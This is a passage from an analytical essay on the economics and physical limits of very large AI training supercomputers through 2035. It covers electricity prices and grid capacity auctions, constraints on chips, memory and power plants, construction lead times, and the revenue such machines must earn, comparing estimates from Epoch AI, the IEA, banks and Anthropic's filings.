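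Until 2024 the first effect seems to have dominated. States where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases, and Ostrovsky notes that prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centers are concentrated, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This is a correlation, and companies may have chosen states with cheap power and spare grid capacity.

The evidence from PJM since then suggests the opposite. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), compared auction revenues with and without data center demand. It estimated that this demand raised 2027/28 revenues by $6.5 billion, or 65.5%, and so accounted for 40% of the total. For the four auctions up to July 2026, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion in capacity charges to data centers, according to Utility Dive.

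Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 came from data centers still to be built. A planned data center can therefore raise bills years before it uses any power, even if its owner later cancels it. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that state consumer advocates and the monitor urged PJM in November 2026 to delay its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would make supply less reliable and that the price cap already protected customers.

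Auction totals also overstate what customers pay, since some utilities own plants or have fixed-price contracts, as PJM (2026) notes of its $16.4 billion July result. Still, New Jersey's utility board called capacity prices the main reason household bills rose by $23 to $28 a month in 2025. It is less clear how much of that increase is due to data centers. Some observers blame PJM's forecasts, and Ostrovsky notes that prices rose much less in Texas, which has also attracted many data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy institute ITIF, also rejects the claim that data centers inevitably raise household bills.

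The outcome depends partly on who pays for new power plants and lines. Regulators can charge data centers for those built to serve them, and Oregon already requires utilities to charge data centers a separate rate. If such rules raised the price of a supercomputer's electricity from $70 to $150 per MWh, enough to cover new gas power at the latest quotes plus $43 for backup and transmission, the yearly cost of the $50 billion site would rise by 6%. Owners could usually afford that, so charging them in full would protect households without ending the build-out. Leaving households to pay may be the greater risk for AI companies, because states could respond by refusing to connect data centers. Delaware has already paused new connections above 25 MW while it writes its rules.

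### If chips become cheap and long-lived

Electricity's share of the cost would grow if competition cut chip makers' profit margins, or if chips improved more slowly and owners kept them longer. In Epoch AI's model, electricity is 7% of the yearly cost in the base case, but over 8% if the computing equipment lasts seven years and under 5% if it lasts three.

The next table shows electricity's share of the combined capital charge and power bill at full load, again assuming a $16 billion facility and a 10% return.

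| Computing equipment for 1 GW | Capital charge per year | Share at $70 per MWh | Share at $150 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion, lasts 5 years | $10.8 billion | 5% | 11% |
| $34 billion, lasts 10 years | $7.4 billion | 8% | 15% |
| $17 billion, lasts 10 years | $4.6 billion | 12% | 22% |
| $8.5 billion, lasts 10 years | $3.3 billion | 16% | 29% |
| free | $1.9 billion | 25% | 41% |

Even if the chips were free, electricity would make up less than half the total cost, because the building, cooling and grid connection would still cost $1.9 billion a year. Electricity would exceed half only if those also became cheaper or its price rose above $210 per MWh.

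Well before that point, though, the price of electricity would begin to influence decisions. If computing equipment cost $8.5 billion per GW, moving from New England to Texas would save 15% of the yearly cost instead of 5%. Cheap chips would also make more machines affordable, which would increase demand for power just as its price began to matter.

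## Checking how fast power plants, grids and chip factories can grow

A company that can afford the electricity still has to wait for someone to build the power plants, the grid connections and the chips. In 2024, Epoch AI examined these limits and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The 9 GW machine that the trends predict would do about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP in 300 days at 30% of its rated speed, which is close to the size of the run that Epoch AI assessed.

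### The limits for 2030

Epoch AI estimated how much of each input the best-supplied developer could obtain by 2030, and the largest training run that amount would allow. The data row is measured in tokens, the word fragments a model reads.

| Limit | Supply for one developer by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
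| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, and chips next.

To estimate how much power the 2030 run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. The 2030 run, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, would use 5,000 times as much compute. Chips four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers and a run three times as long would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

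The supply estimate started from the roughly 40 GW of data centers in the United States in 2024. At 15% growth a year, this would reach 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW for other uses and 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would hold a third of the AI share and could put 80% of that into one training run, which gives 8 GW. The range of 2 to 45 GW reflects uncertainty in each step.

Communication delays matter because the chips must combine their adjustments to the model after each batch of data before starting the next. Larger batches reduce the number of these steps, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data improves the model little. A training run therefore needs a minimum number of steps, each of which takes a minimum time.

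The 2030 machine would stay well below this limit. The 2035 machine is 100 times faster. In 300 days at 30% of its rated speed, it would perform 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP, which is within the range where Epoch AI expects delays to stop further growth. Without faster links or better ways to use large batches, its owner might be unable to devote the whole machine to a single model.

### What has changed since 2024

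AI has taken over data center capacity much faster than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI expected AI in the United States to need 30 GW in 2030, but all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 already need about that much. The 93 large AI sites that the International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks by satellite grew tenfold in capacity in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and will reach about 50 GW when they are complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The central estimate of 8 GW for the largest run of 2030 now looks cautious.

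The range for a single site has held up better. The largest sites of late 2026 need 1 to 2 GW, and Microsoft's Fairwater will need about 2.7 GW in 2028. Epoch AI found it unlikely that a planned American power station could supply more than 3 GW to a data center beside it by 2030, because the most recent plants of that size took about five years to build. A 9 GW machine in 2030 would probably have to span three or four sites of Fairwater's size.

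Power plants have become harder to get. Epoch AI assumed that a gas plant without carbon capture would cost $900 per kW, but recent quotes are more than 2.5 times that. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and manufacturers cannot keep up.

### The 2035 machine beside the world's electricity supply

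In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centers worldwide would use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Its *World Energy Outlook* in November raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh. For 2035, the IEA's 2025 base case was about 1,200 TWh, and its four scenarios ranged from 700 to 1,700 TWh, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*.

The 2035 machine would use 1,500 to 2,000 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centers together would use in the base case. That is about 5 to 6% of the 32,402 TWh the world generated in 2025, a total given in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*.

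Figures for new generating capacity can overstate how much energy a country has added, because a gigawatt of solar panels delivers only about a quarter of a gigawatt on average. In 2025 the United States added roughly 50 GW of capacity and China added more than 500 GW, mostly solar and wind in China's case. Measured by capacity alone, 288 GW is about six years of American additions or seven months of Chinese ones. Growth in electricity use is a better guide to how much extra energy each country supplies. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts growth in 2026 of 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the United States, or about 570 and 85 TWh. The machine would take all the growth from about three years in China or about twenty years in the United States.

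Power capacity could grow faster than it has. The head of the IEA expects the world to add 12,000 GW over the next ten years, against 5,000 GW in the last ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Running the 2035 machine on solar power alone would take about 800 GW of panels, or 7% of the expected additions, which the world could supply but a single country would struggle to provide for one company.

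Other companies will need power too. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the world has 120 GW of data centers and will add another 120 GW by 2030 in the IEA's main scenario. Under Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions, one company can put 26% of AI capacity into a single run. At that share, a 288 GW run implies 1,100 GW of AI data centers, more than four times the 240 GW projected for all data centers in 2030.

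The same share gives a rough estimate of what could be built. If capacity grows after 2030 as fast as electricity use does in the IEA's 2025 base case, it reaches about 305 GW in 2035. If three-quarters of that serves AI, the largest run could draw about 60 GW. Applying an American share to the whole world makes this estimate generous, but the IEA forecasts what it expects companies to build, and they may be able to build more.

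Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, is much more optimistic. It expects the combined capacity of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to grow from 36 GW in 2025 to 144 GW in 2028, according to *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?* by 李. Those four companies would add almost as much in three years as the IEA expects the whole world to add by 2030. If the bank is right, the 9 GW machine is well within reach, but 288 GW would still be twice the four companies' capacity in 2028.

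### How lead times slow growth

Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that growth in compute will slow because larger projects take longer. They defined lead time as the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it, and estimated it from what a company must obtain first.

| What the company needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
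| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From this they derived the rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. The rule fits the table as a whole, but lead time rises faster at the top, by about three years between $3 billion and $300 billion. They are also unsure of the number. Near the end of the essay, they estimate eight months per tenfold increase and call four months plausible.

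Lead times slow growth because investors prefer to raise spending in steps and check the returns on each step before funding the next. Edelman and Ho estimate OpenAI's compute at $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion after 5.3 years, around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it to reach that level around 2035.

One extra year per tenfold increase cannot produce that shift alone. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases, so the delay would move the date only to about 2032. Edelman and Ho reach 2035 by letting the delays accumulate. That makes sense if companies wait for the results of each investment before making the next, but not if they order the next data center while still building the current one.

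Reaching $1 trillion in 2035 means growth of about 1.5 times a year. If the power of the largest machine grew at that rate after 2030, it would reach 68 GW in 2035, close to the 60 GW estimated from the IEA's figures. Because the two methods share few inputs, their agreement makes a machine of this size more believable than one of 288 GW, although both methods rest on rough assumptions.

Lead times vary widely in Edelman and Ho's examples. Colossus took 122 days, while a project of its size would normally take two years. But xAI put it in an existing factory building and used mobile gas turbines for part of the power, which nobody can do at 9 GW. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 GW, to take four to five years. OpenAI's site at Abilene was to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after construction began. Its 824 MW of IT power corresponds to 1.0 to 1.2 GW for the whole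 facility, so the site is at most slightly late.

Construction has not slowed so far in 2026. OpenAI tripled its data center capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.9 GW, and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But this is a weak test, because the sites opening in 2026 result from decisions made one to three years earlier, when the sums were smaller.

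Morgan Stanley finds that the largest cloud companies are already building for the demand of 2027 to 2029, 李 reports, which suggests that they don't wait for returns before building more. The bank also expects their spending on data centers to grow only about 12% in 2028, partly because chips, land, power and labor are scarce. A delay of one or two years therefore seems more plausible than one of five, as long as investors keep funding new projects before earlier ones have paid off.

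### Grid connections and permits

According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, a transmission line in the United States typically takes about ten years to complete, a new power plant recently waited five years on average for a grid connection, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive. It is already too late to start a new line for a machine that opens in June 2030, so the owner has to find sites where the grid has spare capacity or supply its own power. Even for a machine that opens in June 2035, a line that takes ten years should have been started already.

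The shortage is worldwide. Projects totaling more than 2,500 GW, including power plants, storage and large users, are waiting for grid connections, according to Infobae. The IEA estimates that the world needs 26 million km of new lines by 2035, while copper, cables and transformers are already scarce, as Realtid's *Ny prognos* reports.

Connection queues can overstate demand because developers often apply in several places for one project. In Texas and Virginia, the data centers waiting for a connection would together need more power than current peak demand, but the IEA expects that some of this capacity will never be built. Speculative applications still slow down serious ones because grid operators have to study them all.

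Regulators can also stop the process. Texas paused grid approvals in 2026, and Delaware has paused them for large connections. A company that needs 1 GW can build in another state, but one that needs 288 GW, more than three times the highest demand Texas has ever recorded, has fewer alternatives and would need approval from many states at once. Federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Edelman and Ho expect them to matter less under current politics.

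### Chips and memory

The projected growth in the number of chips, from 2 million in 2030 to 21 million in 2035, understates how much more silicon the factories would have to produce. Colossus needs 1.5 kW per chip, while the 2030 machine would need 4.5 kW and the 2035 machine almost 14 kW, so each future "chip" would have to contain far more silicon. If power per area of silicon stays the same, the 2035 machine would need as much silicon as 190 million H100s.

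Epoch AI estimated that 2 million H100s take about 5% of a year's output from the 5-nanometer production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. At the 2024 level of output, the 2030 machine, equivalent to 6 million H100s in silicon, would take 15% of a year's output, and the 2035 machine would take almost five years' output. Epoch AI expected leading-edge production to grow 5 to 20% a year. At the output levels that growth would bring by 2035, the 2035 machine would take between eight months' and almost three years' output, and the lines could make no chips for phones or other AI companies during that time.

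New factories could change this, but a company that wants their chips in 2035 has to commit by about 2030. The 2030 machine will only just have started work by then, so its owner would have to commit before knowing whether the machine pays. A factory not yet under construction would come too late for 2030, so more production by then would have to come from upgrades. These take about two years, mostly because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

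Processors have not been the main shortage so far. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips right beside the processor) and advanced packaging, which joins the two. The IEA reports that a shortage of this memory began around the start of 2026 and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. Its November outlook also lists packaging and power equipment among the bottlenecks that will persist in the coming years, according to Asianet Newsable.

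TSMC planned in 2024 to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026. If it kept up that pace from 2030 to 2035, packaging capacity would grow 10.5-fold, while the largest machine's power, doubling every year, would grow 32-fold. The machine would need three times its 2030 share of the world's packaging. Memory and packaging are more likely to delay the machines of the next few years than to stop them, but they make another five years of doubling much harder.

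### When the leading labs hold most of the compute

For now, a leading AI company can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the chips it makes. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. These two companies, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the total.

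The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, are taking over computing capacity from others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a competitor's supercomputer, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30%. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as world production.

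For the stock of compute to quadruple every year, yearly purchases would have to quadruple too. With price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, spending would have to grow almost threefold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $8 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that this is possible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

This limit would take effect around 2030, when the projection to 2035 begins. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3 times a year. If the largest machine grew at the same rate, and speed per watt kept improving 1.34 times a year, its power would grow 1.7 times a year and reach about 134 GW in 2035. That is less than half the trend projection, even though this estimate assumes chip production keeps growing at its present pace for another nine years.

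Single training runs have more room to grow than companies' total compute. According to the same Epoch AI report, a frontier run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and capacity 2.3 times, that share reaches 20% after about three years. Training compute could therefore stay on trend for a while after growth in companies' total compute starts to slow, and a forecaster who watches only the largest models would notice the slowdown late.

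### Ways around the limits

**On-site gas.** A data center with its own gas plant does not have to wait for the grid, but it needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in the chips' power draw. The IEA estimates that developers must therefore build 30 to 70% more capacity than the data center uses. At $2,500 per kW, the gas plant for a 1 GW data center costs $3.3 to $4.3 billion, or 7 to 9% of a $50 billion site.

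Money is a smaller obstacle than turbines. A large plant ordered in late 2026 could open in 2029 if the manufacturer delivers the turbines on time. American developers had plans for about 180 GW of gas plants linked to data centers in August 2026, according to TRT Haber, but in April only about a fifth of the on-site projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030. The 9 GW machine would need 12 to 15 GW of gas capacity. The 2035 machine would need 370 to 490 GW, which would take 15 to 20 years to build even at the average pace of 2000 to 2010, when the United States added 25 GW of gas plants a year.

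Developers can already train a model across several sites, and Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data center. The sites have to exchange updates after every batch. Epoch AI calculated that each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds on an 11,000 km loop of optical fiber linking the main American data centers. At that speed, a 300-day run could include 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

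The bandwidth of the links sets a tighter limit, of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP with the connections Epoch AI expected for 2030. More fiber would raise that limit at a modest cost compared with the chips. Spreading the hardware across linked sites is the most convincing solution for the 2030 machine. The 2035 machine would need more than a hundred sites of Fairwater's size, and spreading them out would not reduce the number of power plants, turbines or chips it needs.

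**Data centers in orbit.** Satellites can get almost constant sunlight and need no grid connection. Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027 and expects launch prices to fall to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. If satellites weigh 20 kg for each kilowatt they supply, enough of them to supply 1 GW would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Launching them would cost $60 billion at $3,000 per kilogram, roughly today's price, and $4 billion at $200.

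Even the lower sum is more than the satellites would save on electricity, since five years of power for 1 GW costs about $3 billion at $70 per MWh. Putting the computers in orbit would make sense mainly for a company that cannot get power on the ground at a reasonable price. At 100 tonnes per rocket, the 9 GW machine would take 1,800 launches and the 288 GW machine about 58,000, while the world makes only a few hundred launches a year.

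## Working out the revenue a machine must earn

Anyone who manages to build a machine of several gigawatts then has to sell its work for enough to cover its costs. The revenue it needs in a year is:

required revenue = (capital charge + electricity + staff and upkeep) / (1 − margin)

The capital charge already includes the investors' return, so the margin only has to cover income tax, selling costs and a reserve for bad years.

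For the $50 billion site, the first two items come to $11.5 billion a year per GW, assuming computing equipment that lasts five years, a 10% return and electricity at $70 per MWh. If the cost per GW stays the same, the 2030 machine must earn $103 billion a year before staff, upkeep and margin, and the 2035 machine $3.3 trillion. If staff and upkeep add $0.5 billion a year per GW and the margin is 10%, both of which are guesses, the totals rise to $120 billion and $3.8 trillion.

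The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out staff and margin.

| Input changed | Per GW | 2030 machine | 2035 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (5 years, 10% return) | $11.5 billion | $103 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| Computing equipment lasts 3 years | $16.2 billion | $145 billion | $4.7 trillion |
| Computing equipment lasts 7 years | $9.5 billion | $85 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| Required return of 8% | $10.8 billion | $97 billion | $3.1 trillion |
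| Required return of 15% | $13.3 billion | $120 billion | $3.8 trillion |

The share of capacity that customers buy can matter even more. An idle hour costs the owner almost as much as a busy one, so revenue from the hours sold has to cover both. Dividing $11.5 billion by the share sold gives the price the owner must charge for a gigawatt for a year, which is $14.3 billion if customers buy 80% of the capacity and $19.1 billion if they buy 60%. The total revenue the 2030 machine must earn stays at $103 billion either way, so these higher prices should not be compared with a company's actual sales.

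At $50 billion per GW, the 2030 machine costs $450 billion. On the cost trend of Pilz and colleagues, the machine and its facility would cost $290 billion. By the same calculation, the 2030 machine would then have to earn $69 billion a year, and its successor $1.8 trillion. Slow construction raises the required revenue. If the owner pays for the machine an average of one year before it opens, the price effectively rises by 10%, which adds $1.1 billion a year per GW.

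### How serving users pays for training

A developer earns money only while the machine is running finished models for customers, so the revenue from those hours must also cover the cost of the hours spent on training and research.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, can be used to estimate how the company divides its computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at most 27% of that spending served paying customers, and at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. A year earlier, at most 44% served paying customers. If the owner of the 2030 machine divided its capacity as Anthropic did in 2026, about 2.4 GW would serve paying customers and would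 have to earn the whole $103 billion, or $42 billion per GW.

A developer also has much higher staff and selling costs than a company that only rents out chips. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic had half-year revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion. Costs other than compute therefore came to $8 billion, or 49% of revenue. At that ratio, about half of revenue is available for compute, and a developer that used the whole 2030 machine would need revenue of about $200 billion a year. Leaving out share-based pay and the other items that Anthropic excludes from its adjusted results lowers this to about $160 billion.

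A developer has little time to recover the cost of a training run. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months. A 100-day run on the whole 2030 machine would use $28 billion worth of computing time. If the extra profit from the new model also halved every six months, it would have to start at $39 billion a year to repay the run. If it halved every 12 months, it could start at $20 billion a year.

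Revenue probably fades more slowly than a benchmark lead, and PitchBook expects switching costs to keep customers for longer. Customers who were already buying from Anthropic in September 2025 spent about nine times as much a year later (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). But many of them can leave at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*), and five customers provide about a quarter of the revenue. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes partly to its models being weaker for a time relative to competitors'. A developer therefore has to budget for training every year, as it does for electricity.

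### How fast chips lose their value

Estimates of a chip's useful life run from under two years to about six. KPMG (2025) writes that AI chips typically amortize in 18 to 24 months. An older Morgan Stanley model, described by Wccftech, spreads the cost of chips over four years and the cost of infrastructure over ten. The $50 billion site must earn $22 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts two years and $10 billion a year if it lasts six.

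Company accounts are not firm evidence of how long servers last, because managers choose the lifetimes they assume. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened its assumed life for some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half. Writing off $34 billion of equipment over six years instead of three raises reported profit by $5.7 billion a year for the first three years, with no change in revenue.

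Rents are better evidence because they show what customers will pay for chips that are no longer new, and they rose in 2026. Anthropic now rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Muppidi and Hirsch report that its agreement to lease computing power from SpaceX runs through 2029, but that Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice. So a chip installed in 2024 or 2025 may earn rent for four or five years, though nobody has guaranteed it.

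The income of rental companies can be a poor guide to current prices. Longport's *CoreWeave vs. Nebius* reports that CoreWeave has more than 98% of its business in multi-year contracts, so its revenue mostly reflects prices agreed earlier. Its competitor Nebius relies more on contracts of under a year, so a fall in rental prices would show up in Nebius's revenue first.

All this evidence also comes from a time when compute is scarce. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the price of large amounts of compute available soon at up to $50 billion per GW a year. Morgan Stanley's *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip* forecasts that demand will exceed supply for years. If supply caught up, customers would presumably give up the oldest chips first.

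The capital charge also assumes that equipment earns the same amount in each year of its useful life. But if price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, competitors with newer chips can do the same work for 29% less each year, and the owner of an old machine has to lower prices to match. To recover $34 billion over five years with earnings falling at that rate, the equipment would have to earn $14.8 billion in the first year, instead of $9.0 billion, and $3.9 billion in the fifth. The 2030 machine would then need $156 billion in its first year. Extending the life to seven years would lower the first-year figure by only $1 billion per GW, because the equipment would earn so little in the last two years.

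Scarce power gives owners another reason to replace chips that still work. Suppose a 1 GW site earns $23 billion a year with new chips, and that this revenue is divided by 1.34 for each year of the chips' age, matching the yearly improvement in speed per watt. If a new set of equipment always costs $34 billion, the owner earns most by replacing it every five years, though any interval from four to seven years is almost as good. If the site instead earns $50 billion a year with new chips, the best interval is three years. High rents can therefore shorten a chip's life even when old chips are still valuable. Five years is a sensible central assumption, but three is quite possible.

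### What the published estimates assume

Analysts usually express profitability as return on invested capital (ROIC), which is a year's operating profit after tax divided by the money invested. 李 reports Morgan Stanley's 2026 estimates for three ways of using 1 GW of Nvidia's GB300 chips:

| Business | Revenue per GW a year | ROIC |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips | $23 billion | 31% |
| Selling access to a model on one's own machines | $30.4 billion | 46% |
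| Selling access to a model on rented machines | $40.5 billion | 25% |

The second business makes $17.9 billion after tax. At a 46% return, that implies an investment of about $39 billion per GW, very close to Epoch AI's cost estimate. The third percentage is harder to interpret because a company that rents its machines owns few of them, so its ROIC depends heavily on what the analyst counts as invested capital.

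A rough check of the rental figure gives a return of about 35%, after power and a 21% tax, for a $38 billion site whose $26 billion of computing equipment is written off over five years. The return would be 27% if the equipment lasted only three years, and 11% if rents halved. Morgan Stanley's estimated returns depend mainly on 2026 prices. At those prices, even the $50 billion site would cover its capital and power costs if it sold only half its capacity.

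Whole cloud businesses earn lower returns than this. *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?* (Shipp and Beale, 2026) combines the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google into one hypothetical average company and estimates its ROIC at 16.7% in 2025. The cloud businesses' return is probably lower partly because their invested capital includes sites still under construction, while Morgan Stanley's model covers a gigawatt of capacity that is already earning revenue.

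Shipp and Beale then projected four outcomes for 2030. The last column applies their growth rates to the three businesses' combined 2025 revenue of about $278 billion, which includes ordinary cloud services.

| Scenario | Revenue growth per year | ROIC in 2030 | Combined revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | 34% | 17.1% | $1.2 trillion |
| Same demand, more efficient spending | 34% | 22.9% | $1.2 trillion |
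| Weaker demand, spending cut back | 22% | 8.7% | $750 billion |
| Weak demand, spending stays high | 17.8% | 4.7% | $630 billion |

Revenue more than doubles in every scenario, but in the last two scenarios, ROIC falls below the 10% assumed here for the machine. Depreciation is a large part of the reason, rising from 16.8% of revenue in 2025 to 31.6% by 2030 in the consensus case and 52.5% in the worst case.

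SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn more than $100 billion per GW a year by selling model access on GB300 chips, over twice Morgan Stanley's figure. The estimates may differ because SemiAnalysis's covers only the compute that serves customers, while Morgan Stanley's covers all compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, but $1.80 for each dollar it spent on all compute. If it paid $23 billion per GW, its revenue would be $157 billion for each gigawatt that served customers and $42 billion for each gigawatt it used. Only the $42 billion figure can be compared with the cost of a whole machine. MBI Deep Dives' *The ROI Question* quotes and doubts Nvidia's claim that $3 million of its equipment can generate $30 million of revenue, and the same caution applies to that claim.

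JPMorgan calculated in November 2025 that to earn a 10% return on the AI investment it expected through 2030, the industry as a whole would need about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. That equals $35 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management later described the $650 billion as the revenue required by "current" investments, which wrongly suggests that the money has already been spent.

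JPMorgan put total investment at $5.1 trillion before raising its estimate to $5.5 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). A 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion, which leaves only $140 billion a year for power, staff and new chips. If the equipment lasted five years, the capital charge alone would be $1.1 trillion a year. JPMorgan's result would suit long-lived assets such as railways or fiber-optic cables better than chips.

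Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) calculates that the required revenue will reach $2 trillion a year by 2030. It starts from $500 billion of annual capex and assumes that a healthy cloud company spends about a quarter of its revenue on capex. Shipp and Beale put the share at 75 to 80% in 2025, and their consensus case has it falling to 51% in 2030. At 51%, Bain's method would give about $1 trillion.

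Bain also estimates that revenue would fall $800 billion short. The estimate assumes companies move all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvest what AI saves them in sales, marketing, customer support and research. It leaves out revenue from entirely new products, which Bain thinks could help close the gap.

The methods give very different answers for the same machine. The table assumes that Bain's $500 billion a year continues for five years, which makes a total investment of $2.5 trillion.

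| Method | Yearly revenue per dollar invested | 2030 machine, $450 billion | 2035 machine, $14.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $0.13 | $57 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Capital charge and electricity | $0.23 | $103 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| Bain | $0.80 | $360 billion | $11.5 trillion |

JPMorgan's ratio is too low for equipment that wears out in five years. Bain's ratio covers all the costs and profits of a cloud company, so it is too high for judging whether one machine breaks even.

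### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The latest figures for the two leading developers vary in quality. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's $10 billion for the same quarter to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. OpenAI's 2025 accounts were audited but reached the public through the press, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The November figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue is from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

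| Company and period | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | annual accounts in its prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | interim accounts, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | company figure, normally unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | audited, but known only from press reports |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | unnamed source |
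| OpenAI, end of November 2026, annualized | about $50 billion | press report, unaudited |

At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $108 billion a year, about what the 2030 machine would cost in capital and electricity alone. OpenAI is far from covering its costs. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and its annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months. Anthropic came close to breaking even, but its ratio of revenue to compute costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Sacra attributes the drop mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

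Anthropic has already signed compute deals that would bring a bill about the size of the 2030 machine's. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. The deals cover many sites, and some depend on conditions, so they don't prove that anyone will build a single 9 GW machine.

To support the 2030 machine on its own, Anthropic would need about three times its present revenue, which means growing by a third each year until mid-2030. That is modest for a company whose revenue grew 47% in its latest quarter. To support the 2035 machine, a developer with Anthropic's ratio of compute to other costs would need $6.5 trillion a year in revenue, more than a fifth of today's American GDP. Its revenue would have to double every year from 2030 to 2035.

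### Counting each dollar once

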